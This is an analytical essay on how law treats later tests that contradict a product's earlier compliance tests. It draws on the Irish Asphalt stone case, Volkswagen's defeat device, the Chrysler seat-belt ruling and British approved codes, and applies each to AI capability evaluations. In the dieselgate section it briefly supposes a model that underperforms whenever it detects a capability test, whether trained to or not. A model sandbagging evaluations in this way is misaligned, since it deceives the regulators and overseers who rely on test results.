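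The stone contained pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulphur that can make stone swell when it reacts with air and water. Tests of samples taken from under the finished building showed that the stone did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242, particularly because of its sulphur content. In 2011 the Irish High Court relied on these tests and held that Irish Asphalt had broken its contractual duty to supply stone of "merchantable quality" that was fit for its purpose.

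EN 13242 combined a limit with a method. It set categories with maximum values for total sulphur, and it referred to another standard, EN 1744-1, for measuring the sulphur. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice two questions that a developer facing a later finding might also ask:

- Can someone prove a breach of the standard only with the tests that it names, carried out when the product was made or supplied, or also with later tests if they are logically relevant?
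- Must a court presume that a product made to the standard is of good quality, and if so, can only the standard's own tests at the time of supply rebut this?

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by CEN, a private body, because the Commission had requested and supervised the standard and its legal effects depended on publication in the Official Journal. A harmonised standard cited in the Journal is therefore part of EU law.

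The court ruled that EN 13242 did not bind a national court in a contract dispute on how or when to test a product. The Irish courts could use a different test method and rely on tests carried out long after the sale. The court based this on the purpose of the directive behind the standard, which was to remove barriers to trade in construction products. The directive harmonised the rules for putting products on the market but left the rules of evidence in contract disputes to national law.

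The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the second question in the same way. The presumption of fitness existed so that products meeting the standard could circulate freely in the EU. It did not apply when a court had to decide whether a seller had kept its contract. The Court of Justice therefore saw no need to explain how someone could rebut it.

A product can therefore be lawful to sell throughout the EU and still fall short of what the seller owed its customer. The court was much stricter with public authorities. Member states may not impose additional requirements on the sale and use of construction products that meet a harmonised standard, and the court cited a 2014 case that Germany lost for doing so.

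### What the ruling means for AI

The Court of Justice's power to interpret cited standards should carry over easily to AI. If a future standard required "sufficient" computing for a test, and a developer and the Commission disagreed about what that meant, the Court could decide. A dispute about the state of the art under the Code has no such direct route to the Court, because the Code is not a harmonised standard.

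The rulings on contracts probably carry over too. Suppose a bank buys access to a model, and the developer promises in the contract that the model cannot break into networks unaided. If the bank later sues, a national court could probably consider tests with larger budgets, even if the developer followed a cited standard. The AI Act has a wider purpose than the old construction directive, since it also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer might object on that ground, but it is hardly a reason to exclude evidence that a model is dangerous.

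The ruling is a poor guide to a penalty case, because the Commission would be enforcing the same duties that the presumption covers. It could not argue, as the Irish builder could, that the presumption served another purpose. On this point, a developer that followed a standard would be better protected than Irish Asphalt was.

Both sides could still use the judgment. The developer would point out that the court allowed other test methods only in contract disputes, and argue that a company should not be fined for failing a test that was not in the cited standard. The Commission would answer that the court never made the standard's own method binding in other kinds of cases. If only that method could rebut the presumption, a developer that had passed the test would almost always win, however strong the new evidence was.

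The developer's argument is stronger against a fine, because a company needs to know beforehand what conduct will bring a penalty. The Commission's is stronger for a corrective order, which depends on whether the model is dangerous now. Articles 82 and 93 expressly allow action against a dangerous system or model, so the rule against additional requirements does not prevent such an order.

The comparison is also limited because Irish Asphalt's stone did not meet the standard. The court therefore did not have to decide what would happen to a supplier that had fully complied, like a developer that followed its standard and then faces a later finding. In addition, the cracks had already caused a loss, whereas nobody has been harmed in the hypothetical.

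Stone is also easier to test again. Two competent laboratories that measure the sulphur in the same sample should get similar results, and the builder could take samples from under the floor. An AI model's score depends on the budget and software used in the test, and the developer may have replaced the version it first released. A later AI test can therefore contradict an earlier one without either being wrong.

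### Standards that prescribe a test or require a result

How far a standard would protect the developer in the hypothetical depends largely on what the standard requires. The EU's definition of a technical specification covers both performance levels and test methods. For construction products, the Commission asked CEN to write standards in terms of performance as far as practicable, and generally to name only one test method for each characteristic. Naming a single method lets buyers and authorities compare results from different laboratories, but it could also exclude a better method that appears later.

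A simple example shows the difference for AI. Suppose one attempt at a hacking task costs $100 and has a 5% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n)=1-0.95^n.$$

Five attempts find the capability about 23% of the time, and 50 attempts about 92% of the time. The developer makes five attempts, for $500, and all fail. The outside testers later make 50, for $5,000, and one succeeds. Three possible standards would treat these facts differently:

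| What the standard requires | Did the developer meet it? | What the larger test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Make five attempts per task and report the results | Yes | Nothing about whether the developer met it |
| A misuser with $5,000 has less than a 10% chance of success | No, although the developer may not have known | Strong evidence that the model failed the requirement |
| No success in five attempts per task | Yes | Little, because it measured something else |

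If the standard only prescribes the test, the later finding cannot show that the developer departed from the standard. The Commission would have to presume that the developer had met its testing duty, provided the standard covers all of that duty. It could still argue that the developer had not reduced the risk, or wait for a member state to object to the standard. This type of standard offers the developer the most certainty, but it leaves the capability undiscovered 77% of the time.

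If the standard requires a result, the developer never had the presumption, because a misuser with $5,000 in fact has a 92% chance of success. The original test would still be evidence of care, and so could help defend against a fine, but five attempts are weak evidence when the requirement concerns a budget of $5,000. A requirement that set no budget would be even harder on developers. Tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, so even the most careful company could never be sure it had met such a standard.

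The last standard in the table resembles EN 13242, since it sets both a limit and the method for testing compliance. Irish Asphalt could have argued that "total sulphur" meant sulphur measured by the named method. That argument is stronger for an AI developer, because a success rate has no meaning unless the number of attempts is specified. If the standard's limit applies to five attempts, a success in 50 attempts does not show that the model exceeded the limit.

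The Commission could answer by repeating the standard's test. Each repeat has a 23% chance of finding the capability, and four repeats have a 64% chance of finding it at least once. The developer may therefore have met the standard partly by luck. A well-written standard would specify how many repeats count and what happens if their results differ. It would also use many tasks, so that the score depended less on a single lucky attempt.

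EN 18286 is less directly related to the test result than any standard in the table, because it deals with how a company manages its work. A company could follow good procedures for approving tests, keeping records and correcting mistakes, and still approve a test budget that is too small. If such a standard gave a presumption of conformity, it would apply to the company's management. The later finding would hardly affect that presumption, but the presumption would also do little to defend the test itself.

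Any standard can become outdated, but one that sets a fixed procedure is the most likely to. To change the number of attempts, the standards body would have to agree on a new text, and the Commission would have to review and cite it. For EN 18286, citation came three months after adoption, on top of the time spent drafting. Meanwhile, a developer could follow the old procedure and keep the presumption, even after researchers had published a better one.

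Drafters could reduce this problem by prescribing a rule for choosing the budget instead of a fixed amount. A standard could, for example, tell developers to begin with five attempts and keep doubling the total until three doublings in a row bring no success. A developer could prove from its logs that it had followed the rule, so the presumption would remain easy to apply. In the example, a developer following this rule would stop after 40 attempts if none had succeeded. It would find the capability about 87% of the time, at a cost of at most $4,000 per task.

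## Diesel cars that passed the laboratory test and failed on the road

Before the emissions scandal of 2015, diesel cars regularly passed an official laboratory test but gave off several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, on the road. Volkswagen had cheated on the test, while other makers had apparently just built cars that did much better in the laboratory than outside it. The law treated those makers very differently from Volkswagen.

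### How a car gets its approval

A car model needs type approval before its maker can sell it in the EU. The maker presents a representative car for testing, and the approval covers every car built to the same design. The US equivalent is a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

In both systems the emissions test took place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive in place. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments analysed the exhaust. The old European cycle lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of 33 km/h. A fixed cycle makes cars easy to compare, but it also lets engineers know exactly which conditions will be tested.

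According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015), a non-profit research group, US regulators did their own confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles. In the EU, only some member states checked cars already in use, and a bad result had no legal consequences.

### The West Virginia road tests

The ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted each car with a portable emissions analyser, as they report in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They drove on highways, in cities and up a mountain in California, and took one car about 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was about 43 mg/km.

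| Car | Result on the official US cycle | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | About a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory retest | Around or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in the mountains |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed.

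The laboratory results in the table come from the same two cars that performed badly on the road. California's certification laboratory tested them as part of the same project, and both passed. A fault or a later modification therefore could not easily explain the difference between the laboratory and road results.

The road tests did not show why the cars' emissions were so high. Thompson and colleagues did not name the makers or accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less exhaust-cleaning fluid so that drivers could refill it less often. The EPA and California's regulator found the cause only after investigating further. The original project was cheap compared with what followed. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000.

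### Why the certificate did not protect Volkswagen

On 18 September 2015 the EPA sent Volkswagen a notice of violation. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned on the full emissions controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. US law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it.

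A laboratory test samples a small part of a car's behaviour. It represents ordinary driving only if the car's emissions controls work in much the same way on the road as in the laboratory. The defeat device made them work differently, so the test result was accurate but described a mode that customers almost never used.

Volkswagen's certificates for its cars did not protect it. According to EHS Today's *EPA*, the agency reasoned that every car sold in the US needs a certificate and that a car with a defeat device cannot be certified. In effect, the certificates did not cover the cars Volkswagen sold, because they applied only to cars with working emissions controls. By July 2026 the company had paid more than €32 billion over the scandal, mostly in the US, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* (2026).

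The same reasoning would apply to a developer that trained its model to fail whenever it recognised a capability test. The developer could follow every step of a code of practice and still have no defence, because it would have shown the authority a different system from the one it sold.

### High emissions without a defeat device

The gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond Volkswagen. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which diesel cars approved under several generations of EU rules exceeded their limits on the road by an average factor of four to seven. Whether the other makers had broken the law depended on what counted as a defeat device.

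England's High Court ruled on such cars on 10 July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million people against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault, Nissan and other makers. According to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), both sides agreed that the sample cars, which dated from 2012 to 2017, did not have to meet the test limits outside the test, so the claimants had to prove that the cars contained defeat devices.

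Under the court's narrow definition, a defeat device must sense the conditions of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better when it senses them. That difference must also be intended. Proof that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough, and most of the claimants' allegations failed.

Two devices did meet the definition. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later judgment in the same litigation, summarises how they worked:

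- A Mercedes device that controlled the temperature of the engine coolant ran on a timer. In the temperature range of the official test, the timer let it run for slightly longer than the test lasted. Mercedes removed it with a software update in December 2015.
- A Peugeot-Citroën device split each injection of fuel in two when seven conditions were met, and all of them coincided with the most demanding part of the test. Its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but in a road test it ran for only one second.

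The outcome for other makers depended on the definition. Renault and Nissan each faced eight allegations and lost none. The judge also recorded what she would have decided under a wider definition, and by Constable's count, four of the eight allegations against each company would then have succeeded. The claimants are seeking permission to appeal, and meanwhile the damages trial is going ahead only against Mercedes. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, says the ruling creates a "significant divergence" between Great Britain and much of Europe, so a maker cannot assume that the narrow definition protects it elsewhere.

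These were claims for compensation, but the reasoning would limit a regulator too. It could hardly fine a maker for exceeding a limit that did not apply on the road, so it would need a different breach, such as false information in the application for approval or a difference between the approved car and the cars on sale. A maker that told the truth and designed its cars around the test might therefore face no penalty, even if the cars emitted seven times the limit on the road. A buyer might still sue over a promise in the contract, a question the High Court left for a later hearing.

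An AI developer in the EU can rely less on this defence. The AI Act requires developers to carry out state-of-the-art evaluation and reduce systemic risks, so they can't meet all their duties by passing one fixed test, as carmakers could with the laboratory cycle.

The requirement of intention would also leave a gap if lawmakers copied it for AI. A model may learn during training to perform worse when it detects a test, without anyone at the company intending it. The later test would contradict the original as sharply as in Volkswagen's case, but there would be no defeat device under the English definition. The developer's fault, if any, would be failing to look for the behaviour.

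### A permitted ratio between the road and the limit

The EU began work on a better test before the Volkswagen scandal. Thompson and colleagues describe two options a Commission working group was considering in 2014: random driving cycles in the laboratory, which a car could not recognise in advance, and road tests with portable equipment. The ICCT (2014) assembled road data on 15 diesel cars that year, and almost all of its European data came from members of the working group. The Commission chose the road test, called the real driving emissions test.

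Road results vary with traffic, weather and the car's condition. In West Virginia's tests, car A emitted 410 mg/km on one highway run and 810 mg/km on another, when it was in heavier traffic and cleaning its particle filter. A maker could therefore reasonably object to a rule that treated every road result above the laboratory limit as a breach.

The Commission's answer was a conformity factor, a number that fixes how far the road result may exceed the laboratory limit. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) gives the figures for cars with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. During a transitional period the factor was 2.1, so the road limit was

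$$2.1 \times 80\ \text{mg/km} = 168\ \text{mg/km}.$$

A car that emitted 150 mg/km on the road passed, although this was almost twice the laboratory limit. The same car would have failed under the next factor, 1.5, which set a road limit of 120 mg/km. The EU later lowered the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which set a limit of 88 mg/km.

Car B averaged 344 mg/km on its cleanest California route, more than double even the first road limit. Both Volkswagens would have failed on every route. Car C would have passed in the cities and on the highway but not in the mountains, where it averaged 409 mg/km. But the mountain route climbed about 1,000 metres, which might put it outside the conditions the EU test allows.

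Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors because they allowed more pollution than the limit in the legislation. In December 2018 the General Court agreed, holding that the Commission had no power to change the limit because it was an essential element of the law. It also held that the gap the Commission allowed was so large that it was impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

The cities lost on appeal on 13 January 2022, when the Court of Justice ruled that they had no right to bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It therefore did not decide whether the Commission could loosen the limit. The General Court had also said that cars must meet the limit in real driving, which is hard to reconcile with what the parties agreed in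 the English case. Because the General Court's judgment was set aside, that question also remains open.

The cities' case failed partly because the approval rules cover the sale of cars, not their later use. Cities may still keep polluting cars off their streets, even if those cars have type approval. Corrective orders under the AI Act work in a similar way.

The EU also strengthened checks after sale. Since September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has required member states to test a minimum number of vehicles each year and has let the Commission run its own tests. The Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, so failing a later test can have serious consequences. Makers know beforehand what road result will count as a failure because the conformity factor sets the limit.

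### Whether AI scores are stable enough for a fixed tolerance

A conformity factor works for cars because ordinary variation is small compared with the gaps regulators most want to catch. Car A's two highway runs differed by a factor of about two, but even its better run was more than nine times the US limit. A regulator can set the factor between those numbers without punishing many honest makers.

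No tolerance factor would currently separate misconduct from ordinary variation in AI test results, because competent testers' results can differ by anything from almost nothing to a factor of about 24. A factor of 2.1 would catch developers that had done nothing wrong. A factor of 25 would excuse almost everyone and make the limit meaningless, so the General Court's objection to the car factors would apply with more force here.

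Applying a factor to percentages causes a further problem. Suppose a code sets its level of concern at a 50% success rate on hacking tasks and applies a factor of 2.1. To show a breach, the later tester would have to find a rate above 105%, which is impossible. If the level is 2%, the same factor permits 4.2%, so three successes in 50 independent attempts would be a breach. A model with a true success rate of exactly 2% would produce at least three about 8% of the time, so some developers would be in breach through bad luck.

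A tolerance might work better if applied to the cost of finding the capability. Suppose the developer spends $500 per task without success, and the code sets a factor of ten. A later finding would count against the developer only if the outside testers needed $5,000 or less per task. Cost has no upper limit, so this avoids the problem with percentages. The code would have to specify the test software, the scoring rule and the price of computing, as the EU's road test specifies its driving conditions. Otherwise the two budgets would not be comparable.

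To choose the factor, a regulator would need several teams to test the same version of a model under the same rules and report how far their results differed. The differences would show how much disagreement is normal between careful testers. Without this data, the factor could easily be too strict or too generous, and companies would have good reason to lobby for a generous one.

New methods are harder to allow for than road conditions. The weather and hills on Europe's roads change little from year to year, but someone may invent a technique next month that finds the capability for $300. A developer that had spent $500 would then be far outside the tolerance, although nobody could have expected it to use that technique. To give fair notice, the code would have to limit the comparison to methods available when the developer ran its test.

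## Chrysler and the US government's seat-belt test

In the 1990s, the US safety standard for seat belts left out one detail of the test. Chrysler's cars passed when its own engineers filled in that detail, and failed when a government laboratory filled it in differently. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that Chrysler did not have to recall the cars. Makers of diesel cars, by contrast, knew which emissions test their cars had to pass.

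### How car makers certify their own cars

Under US federal law (section 30115 of the U.S. Code), the maker of a car certifies, on a label attached to each vehicle, that it meets the safety standards. The car does not need government approval before sale. The maker may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says it writes the standards and has run a programme of compliance tests since 1968. It explains in a notice that the test procedures in the standards apply to its own tests. A maker can apparently check its cars in some other way, but it risks having them fail when NHTSA tests them. The maker can judge that risk only if it knows how NHTSA will run the test.

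### Two positions for the same metal block

The disputed rule, Standard 210, covers anchorages, the hardware that attaches seat belts to the car. In the test, an L-shaped metal block takes the place of a passenger's hips. Technicians fasten the lap belt over the block and pull the block forward. The force must reach 3,000 pounds within 30 seconds, and the anchorage must then hold for another 10 seconds. The standard dates from 1967 and did not specify where on the seat to place the block before pulling it.

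According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), Chrysler tested its design in November 1993 with the block against the seat back, and certified the 1995 Cirrus and Stratus in March 1995. That July, a laboratory working for NHTSA tested a Cirrus with the block further forward, to keep the belt and its buckles from breaking. One of the rear anchorages failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Standard 210 also allowed testers to prevent belt breakage by replacing the webbing with wire rope.

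Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got a similar result, so it did not dispute the laboratory's measurement. In December it tested again with the block against the seat back. *FMVSS 210 Compliance* (Goldfarb, 1995), a letter from one of Chrysler's lawyers, reported that the anchorages had passed with a margin of about 20%.

According to the first ruling in the case, the District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Chrysler Corp* (1998), nobody at NHTSA had known that the block's position mattered. Chrysler concluded that moving the block forward put 15% more stress on the belt webbing, and so more force on the anchorages. That difference is small compared with many of the gaps between AI tests, but the car passed with the block in one position and failed with it in the other. The laboratory had not recorded where it put the block, and the government later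 gave figures ranging from two to five inches. The judge accepted the test anyway, mainly because Chrysler did not challenge the result. An outside tester who failed to record the budget for an AI test could not count on the developer to leave the result unchallenged.

### Reasonable care and the duty to repair

Section 30112 of the U.S. Code bans the sale of cars that do not meet the standards. It exempts a maker that proves it had no reason to know of the problem, despite exercising reasonable care. The D.C. Circuit, however, wrote as if NHTSA had to prove that a careful maker would have known. The statute's wording is harder on makers than the court's description, and harder than the EU's AI fining rules, under which the Commission must prove negligence or intention.

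Section 30118 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, contains no exception for reasonable care. If the government makes a final decision that a car does not meet a standard or has a safety defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the problem. Under section 30120, the maker can repair the car, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. The remedy is free for cars first bought up to 15 years before the notice or order. A maker can avoid having to notify owners and provide a remedy by persuading the government that the problem is inconsequential to safety.

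Suppose a supplier delivers weak bolts to a carmaker, and no reasonable inspection would have revealed the fault. The carmaker owes no penalty for selling the cars, but it still has to replace the bolts, because they are weak however carefully it inspected them.

The dispute over the repair may take years. Meanwhile, the government can use section 30121, *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, to order the maker to tell owners about the alleged problem and the maker's challenge in court. A similar rule for AI would let customers take precautions while a developer and a regulator argued about a test.

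In February 1998 the District Court applied this distinction to Chrysler. It accepted NHTSA's interpretation of Standard 210 and found that the cars did not comply. But it also found that Chrysler had not violated the law, because NHTSA had not given the company adequate notice of that interpretation. The judge still ordered Chrysler to recall about 91,000 cars. He was unimpressed by its complaint about the expense, because it had earlier told him that a recall would be "relatively inexpensive and easy to accomplish".

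### Why the appeals court blocked the recall

The D.C. Circuit reversed the order in October 1998. Under US constitutional law, a federal agency must give a company fair notice of a rule before taking the company's property for breaking it. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have used the rule and the agency's public statements to identify with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expected.

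The government argued that this protection applied only to punishment. The court answered that a recall is also expensive and so "deprives Chrysler of property no less than a fine". It saw no real difference between "violating" a standard, which the government accepted required notice, and "not complying" with one.

The recall of the car with weak bolts would still go ahead after this ruling. Its maker knew what the standard required but did not know a fact about the car, and a company in that position may escape the penalty but still has to make the repair. Chrysler did not know what the standard required, because NHTSA had not made it clear. A product can't be out of compliance with a rule if the regulator has not given fair notice of it, so the regulator can't penalize the company or require a recall on that ground.

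As its main evidence of notice, NHTSA cited a statement it had published in 1991 that where a standard left a test condition unspecified, cars should generally pass under all such conditions. The court found this too general because it did not mention the block. The government argued in court that cars had to pass with the block in any position where the lap belt would fit anyone from an average six-year-old to a very large man. It had taken that range from a different standard, and its own laboratory had matched only part of it.

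NHTSA's past conduct hurt its case even more. Its diagram of a typical test showed the block against the seat back, and it had run tests that way itself. A regulator that had tested AI models with a fixed budget for years would have similar trouble penalising a developer for using the same budget.

The court qualified its ruling by requiring notice "at least where there is no safety defect at issue", and NHTSA had never claimed that the cars had such a defect. The District Court had called the anchorages a "significant safety problem", but the recall rested only on Standard 210. The statute also allows a recall for a safety defect, so NHTSA might have succeeded if it had proved one.

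The D.C. Circuit has also upheld a recall of cars that a regulator had certified before sale. According to *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980), a summary of the case by the legal publisher ELR, many of Chrysler's 1975 cars failed emissions standards once they were in use, largely because their equipment was very sensitive and difficult to maintain.

### The two rules applied to an AI model

Suppose a US law applies both the reasonable-care exception and the Chrysler ruling to AI. The law requires a model to fail a set of hacking tasks, but outside testers find the hacking capability by spending $5,000 per task.

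| Facts | Penalty | Order to fix the model |
|---|---|---|
| The law states a budget of $5,000, and the developer tests carefully at that budget but misses the capability by chance | No | Yes |
| The law states a budget of $5,000, and the developer spends only $500 | Yes | Yes |
| The law gives no indication of the budget, and the authority alleges only non-compliance | No | No |
| The law gives no indication of the budget, and the authority proves that the model is dangerous | No | Probably, though the D.C. Circuit left this open |

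In the third row, a model would stay on the market without extra safeguards because of a gap in the regulator's text. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the power to order corrections on the danger itself, as the EU did in Article 93 of the AI Act.

The burden of the order may matter too. The D.C. Circuit required notice because a recall was a sufficiently grave sanction. Withdrawing a model would surely be one as well, but a developer that only had to add a filter on its own servers might find it harder to argue that it was owed notice.

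Chrysler's protection also depended on having already sold the cars. A developer that hosts its model sells access every day, and once the authority has told the developer which budget to use, it can hardly claim to lack notice for later sales. Copies that customers have already downloaded are more like the cars Chrysler had sold.

### Whether "state of the art" gives fair notice

Unlike Standard 210, a code that calls for "state of the art" testing, as the EU Code does, gives developers notice that their usual method may not be good enough and that they have to keep up with research. The Chrysler ruling would therefore be little help to a developer that used a method everyone else had abandoned years ago.

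But the phrase doesn't tell a developer how much to spend. In the hypothetical, the developer probably had notice that the budget mattered, especially if the code listed extra computing among its suggested techniques, but it had no notice that $5,000 per task was enough and $3,000 was not. An authority could therefore more easily penalise a developer for never trying a larger budget than for choosing to stop at one reasonable figure over another.

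The authority might copy NHTSA's 1991 statement and announce that a model must pass at any budget the code does not rule out. This would be clear, but no developer could test for it, because a tester can always spend more on computing. In the seat-belt test, the block can move only a few inches before it no longer represents a passenger. The U.S. Code's *Standards* section requires US car standards to be "practicable" and "stated in objective terms", and a requirement covering every possible budget would be hard to defend as practicable.

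In a 1972 case about crash-test dummies, another federal appeals court held that a compliance test is objective only if it can give identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated. An AI model can fail a task and then complete it on the next attempt under the same settings, so a test that relied on a single attempt would not meet that requirement.

### What an expert company can be expected to know

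NHTSA thought that an experienced car maker should have known better. In *Compliance of MY 1995 Cirrus/Stratus with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (Weinstein, 1995), the agency's lawyer replied to Goldfarb that no real passenger could produce the belt position that Chrysler had tested. He also described a review of NHTSA's earlier tests, in which staff found that the block had not been flush against the seat back in 20 of the 21 tests where they could tell its position. Chrysler had received photographs of two tests on its own vehicles.

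The photographs were weaker evidence than they seemed. The District Court noted that technicians took such pictures after applying about 300 pounds of force, which pulled the block forward. The government argued that this force could not fully explain how far forward the block was in some of them. The judge also gave no weight to the fact that Chrysler had never asked NHTSA where to put the block, because it was the agency's job to inform the industry.

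The argument from expertise is stronger for AI. Developers know their own models better than any regulator does, and they sometimes publish methods that raise scores. OpenAI, for example, described how two memory settings tripled a model's score on puzzle games. It could hardly claim surprise if a safety tester later used the same settings.

Even so, a company can know that a method works without knowing that the law requires it. The D.C. Circuit remarked that Chrysler might have satisfied NHTSA "with the aid of a psychic". What a developer knew is good evidence of whether it was careless, but an authority should not be able to use the developer's general expertise to fill every gap in a code.

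The regulator can close many of those gaps by publishing its method. For AI, it could announce the budget range, software and scoring rules it will use, while keeping the tasks secret. But it can't specify a setting if it doesn't know that the setting matters, and NHTSA did not know about the block's position until the Cirrus failed. The District Court saw this as the reason for general policies like the 1991 statement. A code could likewise require developers to report any setting they find that substantially changes a result, so the regulator can add it to the published method.

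Publishing also has to be quick, and for seat belts it was slow. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) describes how the agency responded to the Chrysler ruling. In 2012 the agency proposed replacing the block with a new device shaped more like a person, but manufacturers objected to its cost and design, among other things. In 2015 the agency suggested keeping the block and defining zones for its position, and in 2018 it published research on those zones. It issued the final rule in September 2024, almost 26 years after the ruling, and gave manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

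## Approved codes in British workplace safety and EU data protection

In the Chrysler case, the regulator lost because its standard left out a detail of the test. British workplace law sets out such details in approved codes of practice, and a company that departs from one must prove it met its legal duty in another way. EU data protection law also has approved codes, but following one is evidence of compliance and a factor in setting fines.

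### How the British rule works

Section 16 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, approve codes that give practical guidance on the Act's broad duties. Before approving a code, HSE must consult other public bodies and then get a government minister's consent. It then issues a notice stating which duties the code covers and when the approval takes effect.

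Under section 17, breaking an approved code does not by itself make anyone liable to criminal or civil proceedings. But it matters a great deal in a criminal trial:

1. The prosecution charges a company with breaching a duty for which there was an approved code at the time.
2. It proves that the company did not follow a provision of the code that is relevant to something the prosecution has to prove.
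3. The court must treat that point as proved, unless the company satisfies it that it met the duty in some other way.

HSE's *Proving the offence*, a legal guide for its inspectors, explains that a defendant with such a burden need only show that its account is more likely than not to be true. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose Britain had an approved code that told AI developers to test with at least three computing budgets, and a developer used only one. The prosecution would not have to argue that one budget was too few, but the developer could still avoid conviction by showing, for example, that tests with the same budget had revealed the capability in a control model. If the developer had instead broken only a rule about storing records, that would not prove that its testing was inadequate.

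### No matching protection for following the code

The 1974 Act has no corresponding rule for a company that follows an approved code. The prosecution can accept that the company took every step in the code and still argue that it should have done more.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2024) tells employers that if they follow an approved code they "will be doing enough to comply with the law" on the specific matters it covers. It says only that following its ordinary guidance will "normally" be enough. The assurance about approved codes has practical value because HSE also brings prosecutions, but a court could disagree with HSE's reading of the law.

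A company can also use its compliance as evidence. According to LCCSA's *R v HTM Ltd (2006)* (2006), a summary of a Court of Appeal ruling, a judge may not stop a defendant from presenting evidence that it took all reasonable steps against the risk. Proof that it followed an approved code is an obvious example.

There is a reasonable case for treating companies that depart from a code differently from those that follow it. A company that departs from a code can presumably explain why, while one that follows it may still overlook an obvious danger that the drafters did not foresee. The rule is harsher when the code is out of date, because a company that sensibly replaces an old method with a better one then has to prove that the new method met its duty.

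### What a company must prove without a code

Even if a company has broken no code, section 40 of the 1974 Act can put the burden of proof on it. Many duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the company has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. HSE explains that a company may stop adding precautions only when more would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. That assessment includes what the company could reasonably foresee.

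Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, and raising the budget from $500 to $5,000 per task would cost an extra $450,000. Under a rule like section 40, the developer would have to prove that this expense was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The outcome would depend largely on how dangerous the capability was and how close the model had come to showing it, as it would under the EU Code's principle of proportionality.

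Some British duties apply "so far as is practicable" rather than "so far as is reasonably practicable". Cost does not excuse a breach of these duties, but they require only precautions that are possible in the light of "current knowledge and invention". A developer under such a duty could not skip a larger test because of its cost, but it would not have to use a technique that nobody had invented.

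### A survey that missed asbestos in a school

Prosecutions clearly decided by compliance with an approved code are hard to find. But HSE has prosecuted companies over the refurbishment of a London school after a second survey contradicted the first.

NPS London managed the project for the local council and was responsible for commissioning an asbestos survey from Redhill Analysts. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Squibb Group Ltd* (2019), an employee of Squibb, the demolition contractor, found a large clump of asbestos above a suspended ceiling in July 2012, after demolition had begun. Work stopped, and a different surveyor confirmed that there was asbestos on ceilings throughout the school and that parts already demolished had contained it.

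NPS London and another company, Balfour Beatty, pleaded guilty to health and safety offences. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v NPS London Ltd* (2019), NPS London admitted failing to recognise that the first survey was deficient. Squibb went to trial. Crimeline's *Squibb Group Limited [2019] EWCA Crim 227* reports that Squibb was convicted of failing to protect its employees but acquitted on a charge concerning other people. The court fined NPS London £370,000 and Squibb £400,000, according to Cedrec's *Asbestos fine slashed on appeal* (2019). Squibb's fine fell to £190,000 on appeal.

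The second survey proved that the building contained asbestos, but the fault NPS London admitted was failing to notice what was wrong with the first survey. A developer that hires an outside evaluator could make the same mistake. If the report showed that the evaluator had tried only one small budget, the developer could not defend itself simply by saying that an expert had found nothing. The case does not settle how a court would treat a company whose survey had followed an approved code exactly.

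### When a British code falls behind

HSE can revise a code or, with the minister's consent, withdraw its approval. HSE's *Revised guidance to protect the health, safety and welfare of workers* announced a new version of its workplace code, partly to make companies less likely to do more than the law required. In 2013, HSE withdrew its code on managing health and safety. Brightmine's *Health and safety* says that code and HSE's main management guidance had underpinned safety practice for more than 20 years.

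Section 17 applies only if there was an approved code at the time of the alleged breach. A later revision therefore should not turn earlier work into a breach of the code, but the new text applies to a company that continues the old practice after the revision.

The legal duty can become more demanding before HSE revises the code. HSE advises prosecutors to present expert evidence or industry guidance to show what else a company could have done. Prosecutors could use such evidence against a company that followed an outdated code. The company would cite HSE's assurance that following the code was enough. That argument would be strong if the company did not know of the problem, but much weaker if someone had sent the company a test result showing the danger.

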